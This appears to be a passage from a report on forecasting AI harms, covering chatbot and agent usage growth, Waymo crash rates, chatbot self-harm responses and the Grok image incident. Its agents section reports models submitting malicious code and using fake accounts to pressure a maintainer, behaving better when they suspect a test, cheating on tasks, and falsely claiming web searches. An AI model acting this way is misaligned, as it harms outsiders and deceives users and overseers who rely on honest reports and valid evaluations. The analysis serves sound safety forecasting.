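Image use is an example of a changing share of total use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Suppose the share had been 5% a year earlier, and total messages had grown by half. Multimedia messages would then have grown 2.3-fold (1.5 × 7.8 ÷ 5), and a forecaster of deepfakes who used total messages would have greatly underestimated the growth in exposure. Multimedia messages are still too broad a measure, because they include analysing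 and finding images as well as making them.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that risky conversations tripled from 2024 to 2025 by multiplying the estimated number of American chatbot users by a fixed 0.15%. This assumes the share stayed the same, so their exposure series grows exactly as fast as the number of users. If vulnerable people took up chatbots earlier or later than everybody else, the estimate would not reflect this.

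Chatbot use may have grown more slowly among teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. Character.AI, a platform popular with teenagers, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite. That is growth of 1.6 times, about half the growth they estimate for American chatbot use in general. OpenAI's public data can't settle the matter because the growth figures in its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) exclude under-18s.

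The people exposed to deliberate attacks may not use AI at all. For voice-clone fraud, the relevant exposure is the number of people scammers target, but scammers don't report failed calls. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the population that scammers might target, which they call a rather weak denominator. Because that population hardly changes from year to year, any increase in scam calls would look like an increase in harm per person exposed.

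### How fast AI use is growing

The best public data on what people do with a chatbot come from OpenAI. *How people are using ChatGPT* announced a study of 1.5 million conversations by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. The company now updates similar data regularly. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages sent from July 2024 to September 2026 on accounts managed by individuals. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it is of little use for forecasting harm by agents.

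For totals, forecasters mostly have to collect company announcements. The table compares growth over about a year.

| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | × 1.5 |
| Gemini app, monthly users | 650 million (autumn 2025) | 1 billion (October 2026) | × 1.5 |
| Google's API, tokens per minute | 7 billion (autumn 2025) | 32 billion (October 2026) | × 4.6 |
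| All Google products, tokens per month | 480 trillion (May 2025) | 3,200 trillion (May 2026) | × 6.7 |
| World AI computing capacity | | (mid-2026) | × 2.6 |
| World capacity to run agents | | (mid-2026) | × 4.6 |

The ChatGPT figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* and IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's developer conference. The earlier Gemini and API figures come from CRN Asia's *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*, and the later ones come from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Google's chief executive gave the monthly totals in Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). The capacity estimates come from *Data Insights*, a page of short analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

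Exposure grew by half when measured in users and nearly sevenfold when measured in tokens. If the number of harms doubled over the same period, harm per user would have risen by a third, but harm per token would have fallen by 70%.

One reason for the gap is that each person uses AI more. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* reports that weekly ChatGPT messages rose by more than 500% between July 2024 and July 2025. By then people were sending over 2.5 billion a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Weekly users grew from about 220 million (interpolated from figures Mengesha and colleagues collected) to 700 million, so messages per user nearly doubled. More recently, OpenAI found that people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after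 signing up than at the start. Total use can therefore keep growing for a while even if no new users join.

Another reason is that software uses AI too. An API lets other companies' programs send requests to a model, and one business customer can send millions of requests without adding a user to the Gemini app. Google's API handled 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, which comes to about a quarter of the company's monthly total. The rest passed through its other products and services.

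Agents also use more tokens per action. At every step, an agent typically rereads its instructions and everything it has done so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a task of *n* steps processes about 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens. That gives 55,000 tokens for ten steps and 210,000 for twenty, so doubling the steps almost quadruples the tokens. Real systems often shorten the text they reread, but token counts are still likely to grow faster than an agent's opportunities to do harm.

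Epoch AI's agent estimate measures how many agents the world's chips could run, whether or not anyone uses them that way. In a year, that number grew 4.6 times while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as many agents. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something similar for individual systems. It replays real coding-agent sessions to find how many a system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power. This is closer to agent activity than a token count is. But companies also use chips to train models, and an agent that is summarising a document has less opportunity to do damage than one with access to a bank account.

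**Problems with counting users.** OpenAI's study counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts or two devices could be counted twice (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). A steady overcount would not harm a forecast, but this one may not be steady, because it's unclear when OpenAI began including visitors who aren't logged in.

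ChatGPT's weekly users rose about 11% in five months, from 900 million in late February 2026 to just under 1 billion in late July, and then another 20% in two months. The faster growth may reflect a surge in usage or a change in how users were counted. Announcements also switch between weekly users, monthly users and "active users" with no period given, as in CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

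Adding up companies' user figures overcounts the people who use AI, because many people use several chatbots. ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* cites data from Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, showing that ChatGPT users in the United States who installed Anthropic's rival app Claude were using ChatGPT only 5% less a month later. Surveys avoid this double counting and can measure particular uses. For example, Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults said they had used chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024.

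Counts of agent users are an even less reliable measure of exposure. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, according to *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026). The investment research site Sacra puts OpenAI's coding and work products at 20 million users in mid-August, and IT之家 reports more than 35 million at the end of September. The later figures include ChatGPT Work, a separate agent product for office tasks, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the apparent 22-fold growth in seven months comes from the added product.

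### How well would earlier trends have predicted AI use?

Few people have published numerical forecasts of AI use that we can score, but we can check a target OpenAI set for ChatGPT. The Information reported in late July 2026 that ChatGPT was nearing 1 billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had aimed to reach that number, which puts the target at about the end of 2025. A company's target may be more optimistic than its real forecast.

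We can also reconstruct what simple extrapolation would have predicted. The error ratios below are the projection divided by the actual figure.

| Series and date | Basis of projection | Projected | Actual | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users, December 2025 | OpenAI's target | 1 billion | 850 million | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT weekly users, September 2026 | Doubling every 8 months, as in February–October 2025 | 2.3 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.9 |
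| Google's monthly tokens, May 2026 | 49-fold growth, as in the previous year | 23,800 trillion | 3,200 trillion | 7.4 |
| World AI computing capacity, one year's growth to mid-2026 | 3.3-fold growth, the average since 2022 | × 3.3 | × 2.6 | 1.3 |

The 3.3-fold trend comes from Epoch AI's *AI chip production* dataset, which may measure capacity slightly differently from the later estimate. All four projections were too high because growth slowed. OpenAI reached the projected user count seven months late, but growth was slow enough by then that the projection was only 18% too high.

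An S-curve drawn through the same two user counts in October 2025 would not have helped much if its ceiling was wrong. With a ceiling of 6 billion, roughly the number of people online, it would have predicted 2.0 billion users for September 2026, still 64% too high. A ceiling of 2 billion would have cut the error to 24%. The number of people who could use ChatGPT seems to have been much larger than the number who would soon use it.

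These errors weaken one of the main arguments for splitting the forecast, which is that exposure grows more smoothly than incidents. Extending 2024's growth in recorded incidents gave an error ratio of at most 1.2 for 2025. Forecasts of computing capacity were nearly as accurate, probably because companies order chips and build data centres long before anyone uses them. But capacity is linked to harm only through several intermediate steps.

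### Projecting to 2028

The number of AI users can't exceed the population. Use per person has no similar limit once software works on people's behalf, because a person can type only so many messages a day but can leave many agents running overnight. Computing capacity, price, and how much work people want done limit the use of agents.

Price is quickly becoming less of a limit on AI use. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Demand has risen in response in at least some places. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last, since doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase.

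Budgets also limit growth. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and reached an annualised rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years at that pace would take it to $640 billion, sixteen times OpenAI's annualised revenue in July 2026.

The next table extends one user series and one agent series by two years. Each exponential projection repeats the latest year's growth. The S-curves are logistic and pass through the same two data points, with three ceilings that are assumed rather than estimated.

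| | ChatGPT weekly users, September 2028 | Capacity to run agents, mid-2028 (mid-2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest yearly growth | × 1.5 | × 4.6 |
| Exponential | 2.7 billion | 21 |
| S-curve, high ceiling | 2.4 billion (ceiling 6 billion) | 18 (ceiling 100) |
| S-curve, middle ceiling | 2.1 billion (ceiling 3 billion) | 11 (ceiling 20) |
| S-curve, low ceiling | 1.8 billion (ceiling 2 billion) | 7 (ceiling 10) |

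On a logistic curve, the number of users divided by the difference between the ceiling and that number grows by a constant factor each year. With a ceiling of 3 billion, this ratio was 0.8 ÷ 2.2 = 0.36 in 2025 and 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.67 in 2026, a factor of 1.83. At the same growth factor, the ratio would reach 2.24 in 2028, which corresponds to 2.1 billion users.

The highest projection for users is 1.5 times the lowest. For agents it is almost three times the lowest, and the real uncertainty is larger because nobody has a good argument for any particular ceiling. The number of people using OpenAI's agent products is even harder to project. If it kept growing as it did between February and September 2026, it would exceed the world's population in about October 2027. An S-curve avoids this by levelling off, but with such fast growth it would almost reach its ceiling by 2028, so the forecast would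 depend almost entirely on the forecaster's guess at that ceiling.

Fitting the ceiling to the data doesn't work well either. A logistic curve fitted to ChatGPT's user counts (400 million in February 2025, 850 million in December 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026) levels off at 1.4 billion. If the December figure were 750 million, the curve would level off at 2.2 billion. An error of 100 million is quite possible, given the doubts about how OpenAI counts users.

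A forecaster of all AI incidents has to combine series that grow at very different speeds. Suppose that chatbots cause 90 of this year's 100 incidents and agents cause 10, that harm per use stays constant, and that exposure keeps multiplying at the latest yearly rates, 1.5 times for chatbots and 4.6 times for agents. Incidents would then rise to 181 next year and 414 the year after, when agents would cause just over half of them. Growth in the total would speed up from 81% to 129%, even though neither kind of use was growing faster. If the forecaster applied ChatGPT's user growth to the whole database, they would forecast only 225 incidents for the second year.

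## Is harm per use of AI falling?

Whether harm per use is falling depends on the kind of AI system. Driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers, but their crash rate shows no clear trend. Chatbots' answers to people in suicidal crisis seem to have improved sharply in 2025, though the evidence comes mostly from one company's tests. Among agents, harmful behaviour has become much rarer in one company's newer models and more common in another's. Some models now behave better because they identify the situation as a possible test.

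### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best data, because their operators log every mile and American regulators require them to report crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its total passed 100 million in about July 2025 and 200 million in about February 2026.

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash, regardless of fault. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts.

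| Crashes with | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |

The gap is much too large to be due to chance, but it is harder to tell whether it is growing. In the next table, the first row comes from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The second comes from EVMagz, a trade news site, and the others from Waymo's own updates.

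| Data up to | Miles (millions) | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | | | 85% |
| June 2025 | 96 | 91% | 79% | |
| December 2025 | 170 | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| March 2026 | 221 | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271 | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The steady rise in the serious-injury column is based on very few crashes. Waymo had three serious crashes by March 2026 and no more by June, which was enough to move the figure from 94% to 95%. At the earlier rate, there was about a 50% chance of a quarter with no serious crashes. Waymo also needs a police report before it classifies a crash as serious, so a late report could still add one to the total.

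Waymo's injury rate was higher in 2026 than in the first study, which found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. But the first study's rate is based on about three crashes in 7.1 million miles, which is compatible with any true rate from 0.09 to 1.23 per million miles.

Each Waymo update includes all earlier miles, so recent changes hardly show. Subtracting the March figures from the June figures isolates the latest quarter, which had about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles. That is 0.53 per million, 25% below the 0.71 up to March, but chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The estimated rate for human drivers was also lower on the new miles, at about 3.2 per million compared with 3.9 before, so Waymo was about as safe relative to human drivers as it had been.

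A constant crash rate is a reasonable starting point for forecasting here. Multiplying the March rate by the next quarter's miles gives 36 injury crashes, a third more than the actual number.

**Choosing the human benchmark.** Waymo takes human crash rates from police records and traffic data for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These choices matter because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on San Francisco's streets but 1.95 on Phoenix's. Waymo's advantage also varies by city, from 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco to 65% fewer in Los Angeles.

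The mix of cities is changing, so the overall figure can change even if the cars drive no better or worse. Phoenix made up 37% of Waymo's miles up to March 2026 but only 23% in the following quarter, while Los Angeles rose from 23% to 30%. Waymo (2026) also added Atlanta to the analysis in June. None of these cities gets much snow, so the data cannot show how the cars would do in a northern winter.

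Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

An easier mistake to make is comparing different units. A fleet's crash rate counts how many of its own vehicles crash, while national statistics often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Comparing Waymo's rate with a national rate of crashes would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

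**Criticisms and replies.** CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars of the same age that have driver-assistance features. Waymo's cars are new, while the benchmark includes many old ones. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change safety on today's roads. It also points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving the latest generation of cars.

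Crash data also leave out some harms. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Companies do not have to report such delays as crashes, so a forecast based on crash rates does not count them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police. By that count, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate. This smaller advantage is consistent with the larger one, because the count includes crashes without injuries. The institute could not calculate rates for other driverless-car companies because it had no mileage figures.

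An incident database would list Waymo's 183 injury crashes as AI harms, but not the 841 additional injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same miles. The number of recorded robotaxi incidents can therefore rise while the number of people hurt on the roads falls.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The most detailed estimate for chatbots comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who asked how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users bring up the subject.

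| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Poor responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

They class this as "mitigating" rather than "escalating", because harm per use fell while exposure grew.

To allow for uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and counted the resulting labels. Of the draws, 59% were labelled "mitigating", 10% were labelled "escalating", and 32% were unclassifiable. If the assumed ranges are right, the odds that the harm rate fell rather than rose are about six to one.

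Errors in harm and exposure are related, but the draws are made as if they were independent. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of poor responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the share that went badly. If they overestimated conversations by half, they also overestimated poor responses by half, and the rate stays the same. The trend in the rate therefore depends entirely on that share.

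**Where the 60% comes from.** That share comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 how its models had done on what it called challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. Mengesha and colleagues read the results as follows:

| Period | Poor responses in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to July 2025 | 60% |
| August to September 2025 (GPT-5 released) | 20% |
| October to December 2025 (GPT-5 updated) | 8% |

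OpenAI chose these conversations because they are hard for models, so chatbots probably did much better in ordinary ones. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. The trend could still be right if responses improved by the same proportion in ordinary and hard conversations.

There is some reason to doubt that real conversations improved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared hard test prompts with real use in 13 cases where a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common between models. The hard prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in only seven of them, about as often as a coin toss would. However, the fall from 60% to 8% is very large and followed OpenAI's work on this exact problem, so it would be surprising if real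 conversations had not improved at all.

Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, although ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If ChatGPT had two thirds of the conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots did not improve, poor responses would have fallen from 60% to about 42% of conversations, instead of to 33%, and their number would have doubled.

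The fixed 0.15% share of users applied to every platform also comes from OpenAI. An error in it changes both totals but not the rate, unless the platforms where the subject comes up most often also handle it worst. That might be true of companion chatbots that tend to agree with their users.

Yearly averages hide a peak within 2025 and a sharp fall after it. Combining the same inputs month by month gives roughly 650,000 poor responses in July and 130,000 in December, even though the number of relevant conversations kept growing. At December's pace, there would be about 1.5 million in 2026, whereas extending the yearly growth of 1.7 times would give almost 7 million. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

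The rate of poor responses is also only an indirect measure of injury. Their search of the AI Incident Database found two individual cases of suicide in 2024 and six of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 2025. The number of cases tripled, as did the number of conversations, but with so few cases the rate of severe harm could have risen or fallen.

### Misbehaviour in real conversations

Williams and colleagues measured something closer to a real harm rate. They used an AI grader to check about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool, and reported the results per 100,000 responses.

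The method is meant to predict these rates before a model is released. It takes real conversations with the old model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with seven using the hard prompts.

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The biggest surprise was "calculator hacking", in which, as The Decoder explains, a model used its browser as a calculator and told the user that it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. A forecast that assumes a smooth decline in chatbot harm would miss jumps like this.

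### Agents

Agents can damage other people's systems directly, so researchers measure how often a run includes a forbidden action. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents could access the open internet, and some safety filters were off. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

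Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports ten of 122 runs, or 8%, across all the models AISI ran on the exercise.

Such rates are a poor guide to everyday use because they depend heavily on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models broke into real systems. The company found three in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests that might have had internet access, or one per 47,000. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four cases, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower because most of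 the added transcripts offered little opportunity for a break-in.

**Rates across model versions.** AISI ran eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table lists each company's models from older to newer.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
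|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Anthropic Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
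| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

Anthropic's rate rose steeply and then fell almost to zero, while OpenAI's rose with each version. A forecaster who had seen only Anthropic's first two models would have expected more attacks from the next one. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but the last column shows that this was mostly because it ran into obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might get past them and attack.

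The rule of three puts the upper limit on Opus 5.5's attack rate in such runs at 1%, but the limit may be somewhat higher because its 300 runs repeat the same 100 scenarios.

Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of those models' improvement is real. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

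In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task on which they tend to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task measured agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If a newer model guesses the purpose of a test without being told, its measured rate will fall even if its behaviour in real use stays the same.

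Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness of being tested is affecting its models' behavior more often. The share of audit transcripts in which it appeared to do so rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to figures collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

OpenAI's 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra may overstate how often the model would attack on the real internet. It stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it may have attacked because it believed that nobody could get hurt. But Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when it attacked a real person, so a model's belief that its target is simulated is weak reassurance.

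**The trend from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra differs by task.** In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. In AISI's hacking scenarios, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. These results can both be correct, because a model can become safer at routine programming and more dangerous in a hacking exercise. Routine work had also got worse one version earlier, when OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

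### Why longer tasks can do more harm

An agent's harm rate can fall per action and rise per task at the same time. If each action has a small chance *p* of causing harm and a task takes *n* actions, then the chance that the task causes harm is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly n × p when that is small**

Suppose a developer halves the risk per action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, while the typical task grows from 20 actions to 200. The risk per task then rises fivefold, from 0.2% to 1%. Whether total harm rises depends on how many tasks people run. If one long task replaces ten short ones, the number of actions stays the same and total harm halves. If people run as many tasks as before, total harm rises fivefold.

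A forecaster can count either tasks or actions, but has to use the same unit for exposure and the harm rate. Multiplying growth in tasks by a falling harm rate per action would leave out the increase in actions per task.

The formula assumes that every action is equally risky, but the AISI work gives reasons to doubt this. Its scenarios begin with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and an agent has most reason to try something forbidden after such failures. Mythos 5 also became more likely to describe its real target as simulated as the task went on. If risk per action rises during a task, doubling the task's length more than doubles the harm.

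Autonomy can also increase the harm per use, because an agent left alone overnight can take many more bad steps than one whose work a person approves at each stage. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 took 17 separate forbidden actions across nine of its runs in AISI's exercise.

A model's answers about what it would do don't reliably predict what it does when working. When Järviniemi and colleagues stopped Mythos 5 and asked about the attack, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person, provided they had given it enough evidence. When they let it continue with the same evidence, it attacked anyway. A harm rate based on question-and-answer tests could therefore fall while agents' behaviour stayed the same.

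### What makes a trend in harm per use trustworthy

A harm rate can change because the measurement changed, so tracking it over time requires a fixed definition. In August 2026 OpenAI reported safety results for its models at their lowest reasoning setting, where they reason least before answering, because most use happens there. This is a sensible way to estimate current harm, but comparing these results with tests at a higher setting would confuse differences between models with differences in the test setting. Waymo (2025) notes that the federal rules for reporting driverless-car crashes also changed, in June 2025.

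**A fixed mix of uses.** The overall harm rate is an average over different kinds of use:

**overall harm rate = sum of (share of use × harm rate for that use)**

Overall harm per use can rise even when the rate in each setting stays constant. If human drivers did 80% of their miles in Phoenix and 20% in San Francisco, they would have 2.9 injury crashes per million miles at Waymo's benchmark rates for the two cities. With the shares reversed, they would have 5.8, even though they drove no worse in either city.

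One remedy is to run every model on the same inputs. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and had five successive models rewrite the last reply in each. Any difference in the results then comes from the models or from chance. But old conversations contain no examples of new uses, so a forecaster also needs to know how the mix of uses is changing. It is safer to project the harm rate for each major use separately and then weight each rate by that use's expected share.

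**Data from real use.** Models can often tell a test from a real conversation. The Decoder reports that when researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time. Data from real conversations avoid this problem, but the available data have large gaps. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and requests from other companies' software, where much of agents' work takes place. They also counted misbehaviour whether or not it harmed anyone.

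Without data that meet these conditions, a forecaster may do best to assume that harm per use will stay the same. Williams and colleagues tested this assumption against their simulation by predicting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but on average it was no more accurate.

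## When does harm not grow in proportion to use?

Harm may not double when use doubles, because extra use can make each use safer or more dangerous, one faulty update can harm many people at once, and attackers react to defences. Multiplying projected use by last year's harm rate can therefore give a wrong forecast. An average rate is also little help in predicting disasters that have never happened.

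### The exposure elasticity

A more general formula lets harm grow faster or slower than use:

**harm = k × exposure^b**

Here *k* is a constant and *b* is the exposure elasticity, the percentage change in harm that goes with a 1% change in exposure. Harm is proportional to use when *b* is 1. Harm per use is *k* × exposure^(b − 1), so it falls as use grows if *b* is below 1 and rises if *b* is above 1.

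The best evidence for values below 1 comes from cyclists and pedestrians, who tend to be safer where there are more of them. Travelwest's *Safety in Numbers* describes an early study by Jacobsen that found this pattern in 14 European countries, 47 Danish towns and 68 Californian ones. One possible reason is that drivers learn to expect cyclists.

The usual statistical model, as Elvik describes it, gives each kind of traffic its own exponent:

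**expected accidents = k × (motor vehicles)^b₁ × (cyclists or pedestrians)^b₂ × other risk factors**

Elvik and Bjørnskau pooled published estimates of how accidents grow with traffic volume, alongside other factors such as average speed and the number of lanes. They got exponents of 0.50 for motor vehicles, 0.43 for cyclists and 0.51 for pedestrians. If the number of cyclists doubles while motor traffic stays the same, accidents rise by 35% and the risk per cyclist falls by a third. But if both double, the exponents add up to 0.93 and accidents rise 1.9-fold, almost in proportion. The risk per person in a group therefore falls mainly when that group grows faster than the traffic around it.

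Elvik and Bjørnskau caution that the effect may not be causal. Safe streets may attract cyclists, in which case more cycling elsewhere would not make anyone safer. Elvik (2017) also found a stronger effect where cyclists and pedestrians are few, so forecasts that use an exponent estimated early in a period of growth may underestimate later harm. Another study by Elvik estimated all three exponents at between 0.05 and 0.12. However, its model explained only 21% of the systematic variation in accidents, and factors missing from the model may have distorted the result.

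*b* is likely to be above 1 when harm comes from encounters between users. If every AI trading agent in a market can deal with every other, ten times as many agents make about a hundred times as many pairs, so *b* could be close to 2. Overloaded safeguards have a similar effect. If a company's staff can check 1,000 agent actions a day and the agents take 1,100, then 100 go unchecked. If the number of actions doubles to 2,200, the number unchecked rises twelvefold to 1,200.

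The next table starts with 100 harms and lets use grow tenfold.

| Exposure elasticity | Harms after tenfold growth | Change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 501 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.3 | 1,995 | × 2 |

The error is smaller when use grows less. If *b* is actually 0.7, a forecast that assumes it is 1 will be 13% too high after a year of 1.5-fold growth, similar to ChatGPT's most recent growth, and 58% too high after a year of 4.6-fold growth, similar to the growth in the world's capacity to run agents.

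Estimating *b* for AI is hard. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reported incidents with driverless cars in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 1.9-fold rise, and estimate that miles driven rose 3.3-fold. If nothing else had changed, *b* would be about 0.54. But the software may have improved, the 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, and the reporting rules changed midway through that year. Waymo's own crash rate showed no clear trend as its mileage grew, which fits a *b* of 1.

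Steady growth makes it impossible to tell a low elasticity from better technology. Suppose exposure grows by 50% a year and harm by 30%, both continuously compounded. Harm may be proportional to use while developers cut the risk by 20% a year, or the elasticity *b* may be 0.6 while developers don't reduce the risk at all. Both explanations fit the past, and they give the same forecast for as long as exposure keeps growing by 50%. If exposure growth slows to 10%, harm will fall by 10% a year under the first explanation but rise by 6% a year under the second. A forecaster therefore needs to know which explanation is right to predict when harm will start to fall.

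### One faulty update, millions of harms

Most road crashes involve a few people, but hundreds of millions of people use the same few AI models. In late December 2025, xAI updated Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reports that users used a new picture-editing feature on a mass scale to undress women and children in images.

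*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, 14 times as many.

Estimates of how many images were sexualized differ. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites 6,700 an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) attributes that figure to a 24-hour analysis by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Conger and colleagues give two larger estimates, one from The New York Times and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The hourly averages for these two are calculated from their totals.

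| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 160,000 | 6,700 |
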